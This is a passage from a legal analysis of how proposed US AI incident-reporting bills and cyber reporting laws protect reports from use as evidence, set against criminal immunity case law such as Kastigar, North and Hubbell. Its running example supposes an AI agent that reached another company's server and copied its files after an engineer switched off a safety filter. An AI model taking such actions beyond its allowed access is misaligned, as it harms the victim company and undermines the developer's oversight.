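However, "independently" has two plausible meanings. It could mean that the regulator obtained the logs from the developer's server rather than from the report, in which case the developer has only use immunity. Or it could mean that the report played no part in the regulator's decision to request them, which would give the developer something close to derivative-use immunity against civil regulators.

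The causal reading fits the words better, because "independently" describes how someone obtained the information, not where it was stored. A court might still prefer the server reading. Courts tend to interpret narrowly any rule that withholds evidence, and the causal reading would let a developer put its most damaging facts in a report and then accuse any regulator that investigated them of relying on the report.

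H.R. 9477 also doesn't settle who must prove that evidence was obtained independently of a report, or whether a court should exclude evidence that an agency found by misusing one. A drafter who wanted derivative-use immunity would normally address both questions. A developer would have a respectable argument that the bill provides this immunity, but filing a report in reliance on that argument would be risky.

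The protection is even less clear in criminal cases. The bar on evidence expressly covers them, but the bar on government use refers to an "enforcement action", which may not include a prosecution. The Secretary could share the report with law enforcement agencies, and the restrictions would still apply. But a prosecutor who used the report to find the logs would have a better argument for using them than a civil regulator would.

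Another exception lets agencies use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. An agency could probably use the report to make the developer restore the filter or stop a training run, even though that closely resembles regulating the developer. The bar would matter most when an agency wanted to punish the developer for something that was already over.

### Late reports and subpoenas

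The government could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody could use a false report to prove that the developer had filed one. But the report must state when the developer discovered the incident, so a developer that reports late would have to supply the evidence that it did.

A developer that discovered an incident on June 1 and reported it on June 21 would miss the June 8 deadline by 13 days. At $2 million a day, the maximum penalty would be $26 million. The Secretary would have to consider the developer's culpability and good-faith efforts, and would probably ask for far less. Still, a developer that has missed the deadline and thinks nobody will find out has a reason to stay silent.

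The Secretary could also subpoena records and testimony to check whether a developer had complied. An investigator checking for omissions in the report would naturally ask for the logs and related messages. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could then give these to another agency for a penalty case. The subpoena power is in the same section as the reporting duty, so a developer could argue that it had "submitted" the logs under that section and that the bar on government use applied. But in its subpoena provisions, the bill refers to people who "produce" records and keeps "submit" for reports, which suggests that the bar does not cover subpoenaed logs.

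### The 2022 cyber reporting law

Much of this wording comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require many companies to report serious cyberattacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Its protections, in 6 U.S.C. 681e, bar from evidence and discovery any report made under the law and any record created for "the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". H.R. 9477 repeats this provision almost word for word.

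CIRCIA differs from H.R. 9477 in two ways. Its bar applies in any trial, hearing or other proceeding, whoever the defendant is, so it would also protect an employee. CIRCIA expressly preserves discovery of any record not created solely for the report. H.R. 9477 has no matching sentence, so a court would have to infer the same result from the limits of the bill's bar.

CIRCIA also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate a company, including through enforcement actions. This bar does not apply if a regulator has agreed to accept reports to CISA in place of its own required reports.

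H.R. 9477 leaves out "solely". Perhaps nobody outside Moran's office knows whether his drafters intended the omission to change the bill's meaning, but courts often presume that a legislature changes familiar wording for a reason, and a developer would point this out.

CIRCIA and H.R. 9477 also treat subpoenas differently. If a company fails to report and CISA subpoenas the information, CIRCIA lets the agency pass it to the Attorney General or a regulator, who can use it in a prosecution or an enforcement case. A company that reports on time therefore keeps a protection it would lose if it had to be subpoenaed. A similar rule would make H.R. 9477 clearer and strengthen the incentive to report on time.

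Another part of CIRCIA may do more than the bar on regulating to stop agencies from using reports as leads. Federal agencies may use reported information only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing serious harm and prosecuting crimes arising from the incident. An official who reads a report to find material for an unrelated consumer-protection case is arguably using it for a purpose that isn't on the list. But the statute doesn't exclude evidence an official finds this way, so a company may find the limit hard to enforce.

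The duty to report under CIRCIA has not started. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still continuing as of November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A later article, the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

Information technology is one of the 16 sectors the rule will cover, so it may apply to large AI developers. It probably won't help the developer in the running example much, because CIRCIA concerns attacks on a company's own systems. The attack was on the company whose files the agent copied, so that company would file the report and get the protection. The White House task force's November recommendation seems to divide the parties the same way.

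The victim's logs would remain open to discovery. The proposed rule would require companies to keep records related to a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). A regulator investigating the developer might therefore find logs preserved on the victim's servers.

### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

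The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is technical information about a threat, such as a malicious network address or a description of how an attacker gets past a security control. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections: the shared information is exempt from public-records laws, the company keeps its privilege and trade-secret rights, and federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

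The act permits somewhat more uses than that summary suggests, including prosecuting certain crimes, such as computer fraud. It also bars governments at every level from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities". The word "lawful" limits this protection considerably, because a regulator that accused a developer of breaking the law could argue that the bar didn't apply.

A developer could use the 2015 Act to share the addresses its agent contacted and the technique it used to reach the server. The engineer's message isn't an indicator, and attaching it to a list of addresses wouldn't protect it.

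Congress has renewed the act through a series of short extensions, but it lapsed in October 2025 and again, briefly, in early 2026. Congress then extended it through September 30, and a stopgap funding bill extended it into December, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. It now expires on December 11, 2026. If it lapsed again, it would still protect information shared while it was in force, but the lapse would deter companies from sharing anything new.

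A longer extension depends on the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House passed that bill, H.R. 8800, 216 to 212 on July 22, as Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* (2026). The Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version a week earlier. Separately, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network.

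### "Directly", "solely" and "derived from"

An older statute, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects information that companies voluntarily give the government about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and communications networks. If a company submitted the information in good faith, no government authority or private party may use it "directly" in a civil case without the company's written consent. The statute does not limit anyone's right to obtain the same information by other lawful means.

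The word "directly" leaves room to argue that indirect use is allowed. An agency can't present the company's submission in court, but it can apparently use the submission to work out which records to demand, then present those records. The limit also applies to civil cases and largely doesn't restrict criminal investigations.

"Solely" in CIRCIA refers to where the information came from. A regulator that learned about the intrusion from both the report and the victim's complaint didn't obtain the information solely through the report. The same is probably true if the report led the regulator to subpoena the logs, because it obtained their contents through the subpoena. The sentence preserving discovery of other records makes it hard for a company to win by arguing that the whole chain began with its report.

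"Derived from" can reach much further, to everything someone found because of the report. The federal immunity statute for compelled testimony explicitly covers information "directly or indirectly derived" from the testimony. But "derived" doesn't always have this meaning, as an amendment that Representative Bob Latta filed in June 2026 shows.

Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let AI companies share information about serious security risks without breaking antitrust law. Companies could also agree to delay a dangerous model if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. The amendment would restrict the use and disclosure of that notice, and of information derived from it "that would reveal the substance of such submission".

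An FTC memo summarising the notice would qualify, since reading it would reveal what the notice contained. Suppose the notice also led FTC staff to ask for the companies' emails, and the emails showed that the companies had fixed prices. The staff found the emails because of the notice, but the emails wouldn't reveal what was in it, so the restriction wouldn't cover them. Derivative-use immunity differs from Latta's definition because it depends on how the investigator found the later document, rather than on the document's content.

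The print that Latta wanted to amend is probably the text of the defence bill, because his amendment would add a section to title XVII, which appears to be the title that contains section 1706 of the bill, and the House voted on the bill about a month after he filed. It isn't clear whether the House adopted the amendment.

The table applies each formula to the engineer's message, on the assumption that an investigator found it by following up a protected submission.

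| Wording | Where it appears | Could the investigator use the message? |
|---|---|---|
| "Used directly" | The 2002 critical infrastructure law | Yes |
| Derived information that "would reveal the substance" of the submission | Latta's amendment | Yes, unless the message gives away what the submission contained |
| "Obtained solely through reporting" | CIRCIA | Probably |
| "Information submitted", with an exception for information "obtained independently" | H.R. 9477, for government enforcement | Unclear |
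| "Directly or indirectly derived" | The federal immunity statute | Not against the person who gave the testimony |

H.R. 9477 is therefore more protective than the other AI proposals and the cyber laws it resembles, at least against regulators. If Moran wants the bill to cover evidence that regulators find by using a report, he could remove most of the doubt by adding "or information derived from it" to the bar on government use and defining "derived". If he doesn't, he could copy CIRCIA's sentence about other records.

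### The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and lists no later action.

The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents would include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, so the developer in the running example would probably have to report. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to report.

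The Under Secretary would have to receive reports confidentially and limit access to staff who needed to see them, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports too. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. Federal statutes enacted since 2009 must cite a specific paragraph of that act to create an exemption, so a court is unlikely to infer one from the word "confidentially". The Commerce Department could still withhold trade secrets and some other business information under the act's general exemptions.

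The bill does not limit the use of an incident report as evidence and has no clause preserving privilege. Ordinary law would therefore apply, as it does under SB 53. Plaintiffs and regulators could obtain and use the report, the logs and the engineer's message.

Courts are reluctant to fill this kind of gap. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the FTC demanded a paper company's own copies of reports the company had sent to the Census Bureau. Federal law prohibited the Bureau from revealing those reports, but the Supreme Court held that the prohibition applied only to officials and made the company hand over its copies. Congress later changed the census law to protect such copies. A developer under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as the paper company was.

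Under the bill, licensed organisations that assess the largest developers couldn't be sued over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. The bill gives no immunity to developers that report incidents. Because the drafters wrote one for assessors, a court would probably conclude that they left developers out deliberately.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have fewer reports to write, which helps when the deadline is three days. But states could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. A state attorney general who could no longer require a report under state law could therefore still receive the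 federal report and use it in a consumer-protection case.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June 2 discussion draft of that framework. It would give developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which would include any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures". As with the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive the reports, and nothing in the incident-reporting section limits how anyone uses them.

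The draft does limit how governments can use some information, in a section that would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments couldn't use information that a company gave the Center in connection with the Center's listed duties "to regulate an activity of such entity". The list includes working with "voluntarily provided information" but doesn't mention the compulsory incident reports, which have their own section. A developer that volunteered an account of a near miss might get some protection from regulators, while one that filed a required report probably wouldn't. Private plaintiffs could use either account if they obtained it. Obernolte and Trahan left this limit out of the FRONTIER Act.

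## What does immunity from derivative use mean in criminal law?

In American criminal law, prosecutors can still charge someone who has testified under derivative-use immunity, but they must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of the testimony. H.R. 9477's exception for information "obtained independently" of a report raises a similar question about where information came from, and courts have dealt with that question in criminal cases for more than a century.

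The immunity comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which nobody can be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". A witness who fears prosecution can refuse to answer questions, and the government can override the refusal only by granting immunity at least as broad as the right to stay silent. Congress doesn't have to meet that minimum when it offers a safe harbour for voluntary reports. Whether companies can claim the constitutional protection is a separate question.

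### From Counselman to Kastigar

Around 1890, a federal grand jury (a panel that decides whether to bring charges) was investigating secret discounts on railway freight. It asked a grain merchant, Charles Counselman, whether he had paid less than the published rate. He refused to answer because accepting an illegal discount carried a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison.

A federal statute already barred anyone from giving a witness's testimony in evidence, or using it against him "in any manner", in a federal criminal case. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection was not enough. The statute kept Counselman's words out of a trial, but it did not prevent prosecutors from using them "to search out other testimony to be used in evidence against him". If he had named the railway agent who gave him the discount, for example, they could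 have called the agent as a witness. The Court therefore upheld his refusal to answer.

In Counselman v. Hitchcock, the Supreme Court read "in any manner" as covering only the testimony itself, though the words look broad enough to cover leads drawn from it. This should worry a developer that relies on H.R. 9477, which would bar governments from using "information submitted" but does not mention information derived from it. The narrow reading helped Counselman because he hadn't answered yet and could stay silent, but a developer would get the same reading after it had filed its report.

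The Court also wrote that a valid immunity statute must give "absolute immunity against future prosecution" for the offence in question. In response, a senator introduced a bill for transactional immunity sixteen days later. The bill became law in 1893 and was the model for most federal immunity statutes until 1970.

*Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964) concerned testimony compelled by one government that another might use. A harbour commission run jointly by New York and New Jersey had questioned witnesses about a work stoppage on the Hoboken piers. Both states gave the witnesses immunity under their own laws, but they still refused to answer because federal prosecutors could have used what they said. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could compel the answers only if federal officials could not use the testimony "and its fruits" in a prosecution of the witness. It then barred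 federal officials from doing so, which meant the witnesses had to answer.

Under *Murphy*, a federal prosecutor can't use the transcript of testimony that a witness gave under a state's grant of immunity. H.R. 9477, by contrast, wouldn't stop California's attorney general from using the state's own copy of an incident report.

In 1970 Congress replaced transactional immunity with a ban on use and derivative use. The next year, prosecutors called two witnesses before a California grand jury. The witnesses refused to testify, arguing that *Counselman* required transactional immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument by five votes to two. The majority treated the sentence in *Counselman* about absolute immunity as unnecessary to that decision, and held that the old statute was defective because it let prosecutors use leads from compelled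 testimony.

The majority reasoned that the right to silence guarantees only that a person's own compelled words won't contribute to their punishment, and had never guaranteed that a silent person would escape prosecution. It compared compelled testimony with a coerced confession. If police force a suspect to confess, prosecutors can't use the confession or the evidence it led to, but they can still try the suspect on other evidence. The majority saw no reason to treat a witness who testified under a lawful order more generously.

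Justice William Douglas dissented and quoted a practical point that Justice William Brennan had made in an earlier case. With transactional immunity, a court only has to decide whether the charge relates to the subject of the testimony, so the witness and the government both know which charges are barred. A witness with derivative-use immunity has to wait to see whether prosecutors can prove where their evidence came from.

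### What section 6002 protects

The 1970 statute is section 6002 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies when a witness claims the right to silence in a proceeding before a federal court, grand jury, agency or congressional committee, and the person presiding communicates an order to testify. The witness must then answer, but neither the testimony nor "any information directly or indirectly derived from" it "may be used against the witness in any criminal case". The protection also covers "other information" the witness provides under the order, such as documents. It doesn't apply in prosecutions for perjury, false statements or failing to comply with the order.

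A federal prosecutor seeking this immunity for a witness needs approval from a senior Justice Department official before asking a court for an order, and an agency needs the Attorney General's approval before issuing one. A congressional committee needs a two-thirds vote of its members and must give the Attorney General ten days' notice. A developer that only files an incident report gets no immunity under section 6002, because it hasn't refused to speak and nobody has ordered it to speak.

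The protection also has limits for people who qualify. Suppose the engineer in the example testifies under an order that he switched off the filter and messaged a colleague about it, and prosecutors then find the message. They couldn't use it against him in a criminal case without an independent source, but they could use it against the colleague because section 6002 protects only the witness. The section also covers only criminal cases, so it wouldn't stop the company whose files the agent copied from using the message in a civil lawsuit against the engineer.

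### How a Kastigar hearing works

When prosecutors charge someone who has testified under immunity, the judge normally holds a "Kastigar hearing" to find out where the prosecutors' evidence came from. The defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the charges. He doesn't have to show that prosecutors misused the testimony, which would be difficult because they hold the records of their investigation.

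The burden then moves to the prosecution. The Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony", not just deny that they used the testimony. In *United States v. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that most courts require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that an independent source is more likely than not. This standard is much easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but prosecutors must meet it for everything they want to use.

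Evidence can be tainted regardless of where it was stored. A bank record that existed for years before the defendant testified is still tainted if prosecutors asked for it because of the testimony. *Kastigar* expressly bars evidence that investigators obtain by focusing on a witness because of what he disclosed. If a court gave "independently" in H.R. 9477 the same meaning, it would adopt the reading that favours the developer, but the bill doesn't require this.

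The prosecution of Bartholomew Rivieccio, a New York property developer, illustrates tracing. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in 1991, describes a scheme in which Rivieccio bribed officers of a credit union to lend him money. He testified under immunity in 1987 and named his accountant, Ralph Strafaci, among his associates. Strafaci later testified at Rivieccio's trial. Rivieccio argued that his own testimony had led prosecutors to Strafaci, or had at least made them focus on Strafaci.

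The prosecution traced its knowledge of Strafaci to 1986. An employee of the credit union had disclosed the scheme, which prompted an investigation. While searching Rivieccio's offices under a warrant, an investigator met Strafaci, learned that he was the accountant for Rivieccio's companies, and asked him to have a lawyer call. All of this happened before Rivieccio testified, and the judge found that nothing in the testimony would have made prosecutors focus on Strafaci. The brief is one side's account, but the appeals court upheld the judge's finding.

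Judges can hold the hearing before, during or after the trial. They most often hold it before, though the judge in Rivieccio's case waited until the jury had convicted him. The judge must make specific findings about the source of the evidence, and an appeals court can't fill gaps by assuming findings that favour the government. Careful prosecutors therefore document what they know before a witness testifies, and sometimes file that record with the court under seal.

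The remedy depends on where prosecutors used the tainted evidence. If they used it at trial, the defendant can get a new trial. If they used it before the grand jury, several appeals courts would dismiss the indictment (the formal charges). The Second Circuit, which includes New York, generally wouldn't unless the same grand jury had heard the defendant's immunised testimony or had relied almost entirely on tainted evidence. A conviction can still stand if the judge is sure beyond reasonable doubt that the misuse made no difference.

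### Witnesses who have heard the testimony

It is harder to trace where a witness's knowledge came from than how prosecutors found the witness. In July 1987 Oliver North, a former National Security Council official, testified to Congress for six days about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had given him immunity under section 6002. Television networks broadcast his testimony live, and many witnesses who later testified against him had watched or read about it.

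A separate team of prosecutors under an independent counsel (a prosecutor whom a panel of judges appoints to investigate senior officials) had prepared for this problem by documenting its leads to every significant witness and warning grand jurors to avoid news about the testimony. The trial judge accepted that the team had known about its substantive witnesses before Congress granted the first immunity. He also found that the testimony had probably refreshed many witnesses' memories, but he didn't think this mattered as long as they told the truth. A jury convicted North on three counts.

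The D.C. Circuit vacated North's convictions. It reasoned that a witness's evidence can depend on what the defendant said even if prosecutors learned the witness's name independently. For example, if a former colleague of North's had forgotten a meeting until he watched North describe it on television, the colleague's evidence about it would be tainted. The court held that prosecutors also use immunised testimony when a witness relies on it to organise his account or change an earlier one.

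The trial judge therefore had to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the prosecutors' ignorance of the testimony proved their evidence was independent. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in a second opinion, *United States v. North*. Chief Judge Patricia Wald had dissented from the original decision, writing in *United States v. Oliver L. North* that North had received the essentials of a fair trial and that she would have upheld his convictions.

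The prosecution never managed to carry out the line-by-line review. In September 1991 Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor and an important trial witness, said in court that watching North testify had influenced his own evidence. The independent counsel then dropped the case. Two months later, in *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions of North's former superior, John Poindexter, because the prosecution hadn't met its burden.

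Exposure is sometimes easy to rule out. *United States v. Kilroy* (1994), also from the D.C. Circuit, concerned information that the government had developed in breach of an immunity agreement. The trial court found that one grand jury witness had never had access to the information before he testified, so he couldn't have passed it on. North's prosecutors couldn't rule out exposure for witnesses who had seen him testify on television.

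The case against guards from the security company Blackwater shows that item-by-item tracing can also help prosecutors. In September 2007 the guards shot and killed at least 14 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The State Department required guards to make written statements, on forms stating that neither the statements nor any evidence gained from them would be used in a criminal case. Journalists obtained the statements and published parts of them, and important witnesses read the coverage.

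A judge dismissed the charges in December 2009. In *United States v. Slough* (2011), the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision because the judge had treated witnesses' entire testimony as tainted when only parts might have been. A witness who had read a guard's statement could still describe events he had seen himself. The government brought in new prosecutors, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014. An appeals court later ordered a new trial for one of them on other grounds. That trial ended in a hung jury, and another jury convicted him in December 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

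*United States v. Allen*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2017, involved testimony that a foreign government had compelled. British regulators had questioned Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, two former Rabobank traders, about manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The traders could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. British law protected them against direct use of their answers but not against derivative use.

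The regulators gave transcripts of the interviews to Paul Robson, a former colleague whom they were also investigating. He read them closely and took notes. Robson later pleaded guilty in the United States and became an important witness against Allen and Conti. After a jury convicted them, the trial judge accepted Robson's assurance that his evidence came from his own experience.

The Second Circuit threw out the convictions and the charges. It held that the Fifth Amendment applies in an American trial even if a foreign government compelled the testimony. It also held that prosecutors who rely on a witness with substantial exposure to compelled testimony must at least prove that it didn't shape, alter or affect the evidence they used. Robson's general denial didn't prove this, since his account had changed materially after he read the transcripts. The British rule gave only use immunity,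 so on the same facts it would have left Robson's evidence available.

### Documents that a defendant hands over

Most of the evidence in an AI incident will be documents, and the Fifth Amendment generally doesn't protect the contents of documents written voluntarily. But handing them over, which lawyers call the act of production, may itself reveal something. If a subpoena demands "all messages about the filter", an engineer who produces them confirms that they exist, that he has them and that they are genuine.

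Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, received a subpoena in 1996 for 11 categories of documents. He claimed the right to silence, received immunity under section 6002, and produced 13,120 pages. Prosecutors used the pages to charge him with tax offences and fraud. They argued that they could do this because they wouldn't tell the jury where the documents came from, and because Hubbell had created the contents voluntarily.

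The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). The prosecutors hadn't known about the documents until Hubbell used his knowledge to find, select and assemble them, so the charges derived from his immunised act of producing them. The Court compared his work to telling someone the combination to a wall safe rather than handing over the key to a strongbox.

Under *Hubbell*, an immunity can cover pre-existing records, depending on what the government already knew. If prosecutors could have shown that they knew the documents existed and where Hubbell kept them, his handing them over would have added little. Prosecutors can also avoid relying on a suspect to produce documents by using a search warrant, which doesn't require the suspect to identify anything. The agents in Rivieccio's case seized many of their documents this way.

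A legislature can avoid the difficulty by writing a different rule. CIRCIA, for instance, leaves records open to discovery unless they were created solely for a report. A company whose report pointed to a log would have trouble using *Hubbell* to resist discovery of that log, since the case interprets a constitutional right and a statute worded differently from CIRCIA.

### Deciding whom to investigate or charge

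Prosecutors can also benefit from immunised testimony without gaining any evidence from it. They might read it and decide to bring charges, refuse a plea bargain or change the order of their questions. Lawyers call this non-evidentiary use, and appeals courts disagree about whether *Kastigar* forbids it.

In 1990, the D.C. Circuit described a split among federal appeals courts over whether *Kastigar* prohibits non-evidentiary use of immunized testimony. Decisions from the Third and Eighth Circuits held or strongly suggested that it does, while decisions from the First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits took the opposite view. The D.C. Circuit left the question open because it found that North's prosecutors hadn't made any such use of his testimony. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

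In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a federal prosecutor had read three volumes of the defendant's testimony to a state grand jury without realising that the defendant had immunity. The Eighth Circuit doubted that anyone could read so much and then ignore it when planning a prosecution, and it overturned the conviction. The wording of section 6002 supports the view that prosecutors may not use immunised testimony in their planning, since it bars them from using the testimony "against the witness" and doesn't limit the ban to evidence.

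The opposing view is based largely on practicality. A prosecutor can produce a dated search warrant to show how he found an accountant, but he has no similar record of why he decided to prosecute. The Second Circuit refused to bar a prosecution just because immunized testimony "might have tangentially influenced the prosecutor's thought processes". In Rivieccio's case, an investigator asked a prosecutor who had questioned Rivieccio what kind of witness he was, and learned that he came across as a "wise guy". The judge held that this didn't matter, partly because Rivieccio chose not to testify at his trial.

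Even in the more permissive circuits, prosecutors can't read the testimony, open an investigation because of it and use the evidence they find, since that evidence would be derivative. The circuits disagree about cases in which all the evidence is independent of the testimony but the testimony influenced a decision about how to use that evidence. For example, prosecutors might already have the logs and the engineer's message from the victim's complaint, but decide to charge the engineer only after reading his immunised account.

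This matters for incident-reporting rules because agencies receive more complaints than they can pursue. If a report leads an agency to pursue a developer on which it already had a complete file, a ban on derivative evidence might give the developer no protection. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict the agency's decision to open a case, and a court would then have to examine the agency's reasons.

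### Proffer agreements

Someone who wants to cooperate with prosecutors often meets with them first under a proffer agreement, a letter in which the prosecutors promise limited protection for what the person says at the meeting. The meeting lets prosecutors judge what a potential witness knows before they offer a plea bargain or formal immunity. The agreement is a contract, so the protection depends mainly on its wording.

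A typical agreement stops prosecutors from presenting the person's statements in their main case at trial. But it commonly lets them follow leads from the statements and use whatever they find, and the person gives up the right to a Kastigar hearing. Prosecutors insist on this so that talking to a suspect doesn't force them to trace the source of every later piece of evidence.

Under such an agreement, if the engineer told prosecutors about his message, they could subpoena it and use it to convict him. Most agreements also let prosecutors use the statements themselves if the person later contradicts them at trial. The Supreme Court upheld a waiver of this kind in *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995).

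A witness with enough bargaining power can negotiate a promise against derivative use, or even a promise not to prosecute at all. Unlike a witness compelled to testify under section 6002, this witness can decline the offer and stay silent, so prosecutors can offer less protection than the Fifth Amendment requires for compelled testimony. A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss has a similar choice, but its safe harbour comes from a statute, so it usually can't negotiate the terms.

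### Does it become transactional immunity in practice?

Critics argue that derivative-use immunity amounts to transactional immunity because tracing evidence to its source is so difficult. North, Poindexter, Hubbell, Allen and Conti all escaped the convictions or charges that depended on tainted evidence. The government took about seven years to convict the Blackwater guards. On this view, a legislature that gives derivative-use immunity to people who report should expect to lose the chance to punish them.

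Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented in *Kastigar*, worried instead that the immunity would protect witnesses too little. Only the government can trace how information moves through an investigation, and even an honest prosecutor can't be sure what hundreds of investigators and other employees did with it. In his view, the majority had set out "a loose net to trap tainted evidence". *North* and *Allen* partly address his concern, because those courts didn't accept the government's assurances. But the exposure in those cases couldn't be hidden, and a private conversation between two investigators would be much harder to discover.

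Rivieccio's conviction is evidence against the critics' claim. He had testified about his companies and associates, and the prosecutor who tried the case had read one volume of the testimony and glanced at another. Even so, Rivieccio conceded after the trial that all the evidence against him except Strafaci's had independent sources. The Justice Department had started investigating more than a year before he testified. Three accomplices had agreed to plead guilty and cooperate, and his testimony stayed in grand jury transcripts that the public couldn't read.

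Rivieccio also claimed that prosecutors had misused his testimony before the grand jury that indicted him. The Second Circuit held that he couldn't get the charges dismissed even if they had. Several other appeals courts would have required the government to show an independent source for the grand jury evidence, but the indictment would probably have survived there too, because the trial judge thought any misuse was harmless.

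These cases don't show how often derivative-use immunity prevents a conviction. Prosecutors tend not to charge a witness if they expect to lose at a Kastigar hearing. Justice Department policy also generally requires the Attorney General's written authorisation before they charge a witness over matters disclosed under an immunity order. Counting the cases that never reach a court would probably make the immunity look stronger than it does in the published decisions.

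Still, the convictions show that derivative-use immunity isn't the same as transactional immunity. Prosecutors do best when they gather their evidence before the witness speaks and keep the testimony from other witnesses. An AI incident report often comes at the start of an investigation, when the authorities may have no evidence of their own. Derivative-use immunity for such a report would protect almost as much as transactional immunity, unless a victim or another outsider had already noticed the incident.

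## Must the law give immunity when reporting is compulsory?

In the United States, a legislature can force a company to report an AI incident without giving it immunity, because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. Individuals do have that privilege, but a legislature can still make them file some reports without giving them immunity. EU law protects companies slightly more, since the European Commission can't force a company to admit that it broke the rules. German law goes further for data-breach notifications, although lawyers disagree about how far.

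### Why a company can't refuse

*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) arose from a grand jury investigation under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Hale, an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company, refused to answer questions or hand over the company's papers. A statute gave Hale himself immunity, but he argued that the evidence might incriminate the company.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a witness can't claim the privilege for someone else, even an employer. It also held that a corporation can't withhold its books and papers, because it gets its existence and powers from the state, which may check how it has used those powers. The Court also reasoned that investigators could ordinarily prove an antitrust conspiracy only through the companies' own agents, so a corporate privilege would make the Sherman Act almost useless.

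The subpoena demanded, among other things, every letter the company had received from more than a dozen other companies since its founding. The Court did agree with the company that this was unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. A developer could likewise object to a demand for every message its staff had ever sent, but it would have little hope of resisting a demand for one night's network logs.

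### What the person who supplies the report can refuse

A company can act only through people, some of whom may have committed crimes. Randy Braswell ran a Mississippi equipment business through two corporations. His wife and mother were directors but had no authority over the business. When a grand jury demanded the corporations' records in 1986, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally.

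In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Braswell had to produce his corporations' records. If he had never incorporated his business, he could have tried to show that producing the records would amount to testifying against himself. But he held them as the corporations' agent, so the Court treated producing them as the corporations' act. *Hubbell* therefore doesn't help an employee who holds a company's records, because the government in that case had demanded a man's own papers.

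The engineer in the running example couldn't keep his message from investigators if it was a company record. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer can't withhold a corporation's documents just because he wrote or signed them. A message on the engineer's own phone would be a harder case, because he might not hold it on the company's behalf.

An individual keeps two protections. Prosecutors can't tell a jury that he handed over the company's records, although they can show that the company did, and the jury can draw conclusions from his position there. He can also refuse to give oral testimony that would incriminate him. The *Braswell* majority based this distinction between handing over records and testifying on the case of Curcio, a union official who didn't have the union's books and could lawfully refuse to say where they were.

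An incident report falls between a record and testimony. It doesn't exist until someone writes it, and that person may have to explain what they did. Suppose a statute required a developer's head of safety to sign the report, and she had approved switching off the filter. She could reasonably argue that the government was compelling her own testimony. The developer would still have to report, and would normally have to find someone else to write and sign it.

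That solution may not work at a very small company. The *Braswell* majority left open what should happen if the custodian is the corporation's only employee and officer, so that a jury would inevitably know who produced the records. A one-person AI company with a duty to report would face the same problem, since its founder could not ask anyone else to make the report.

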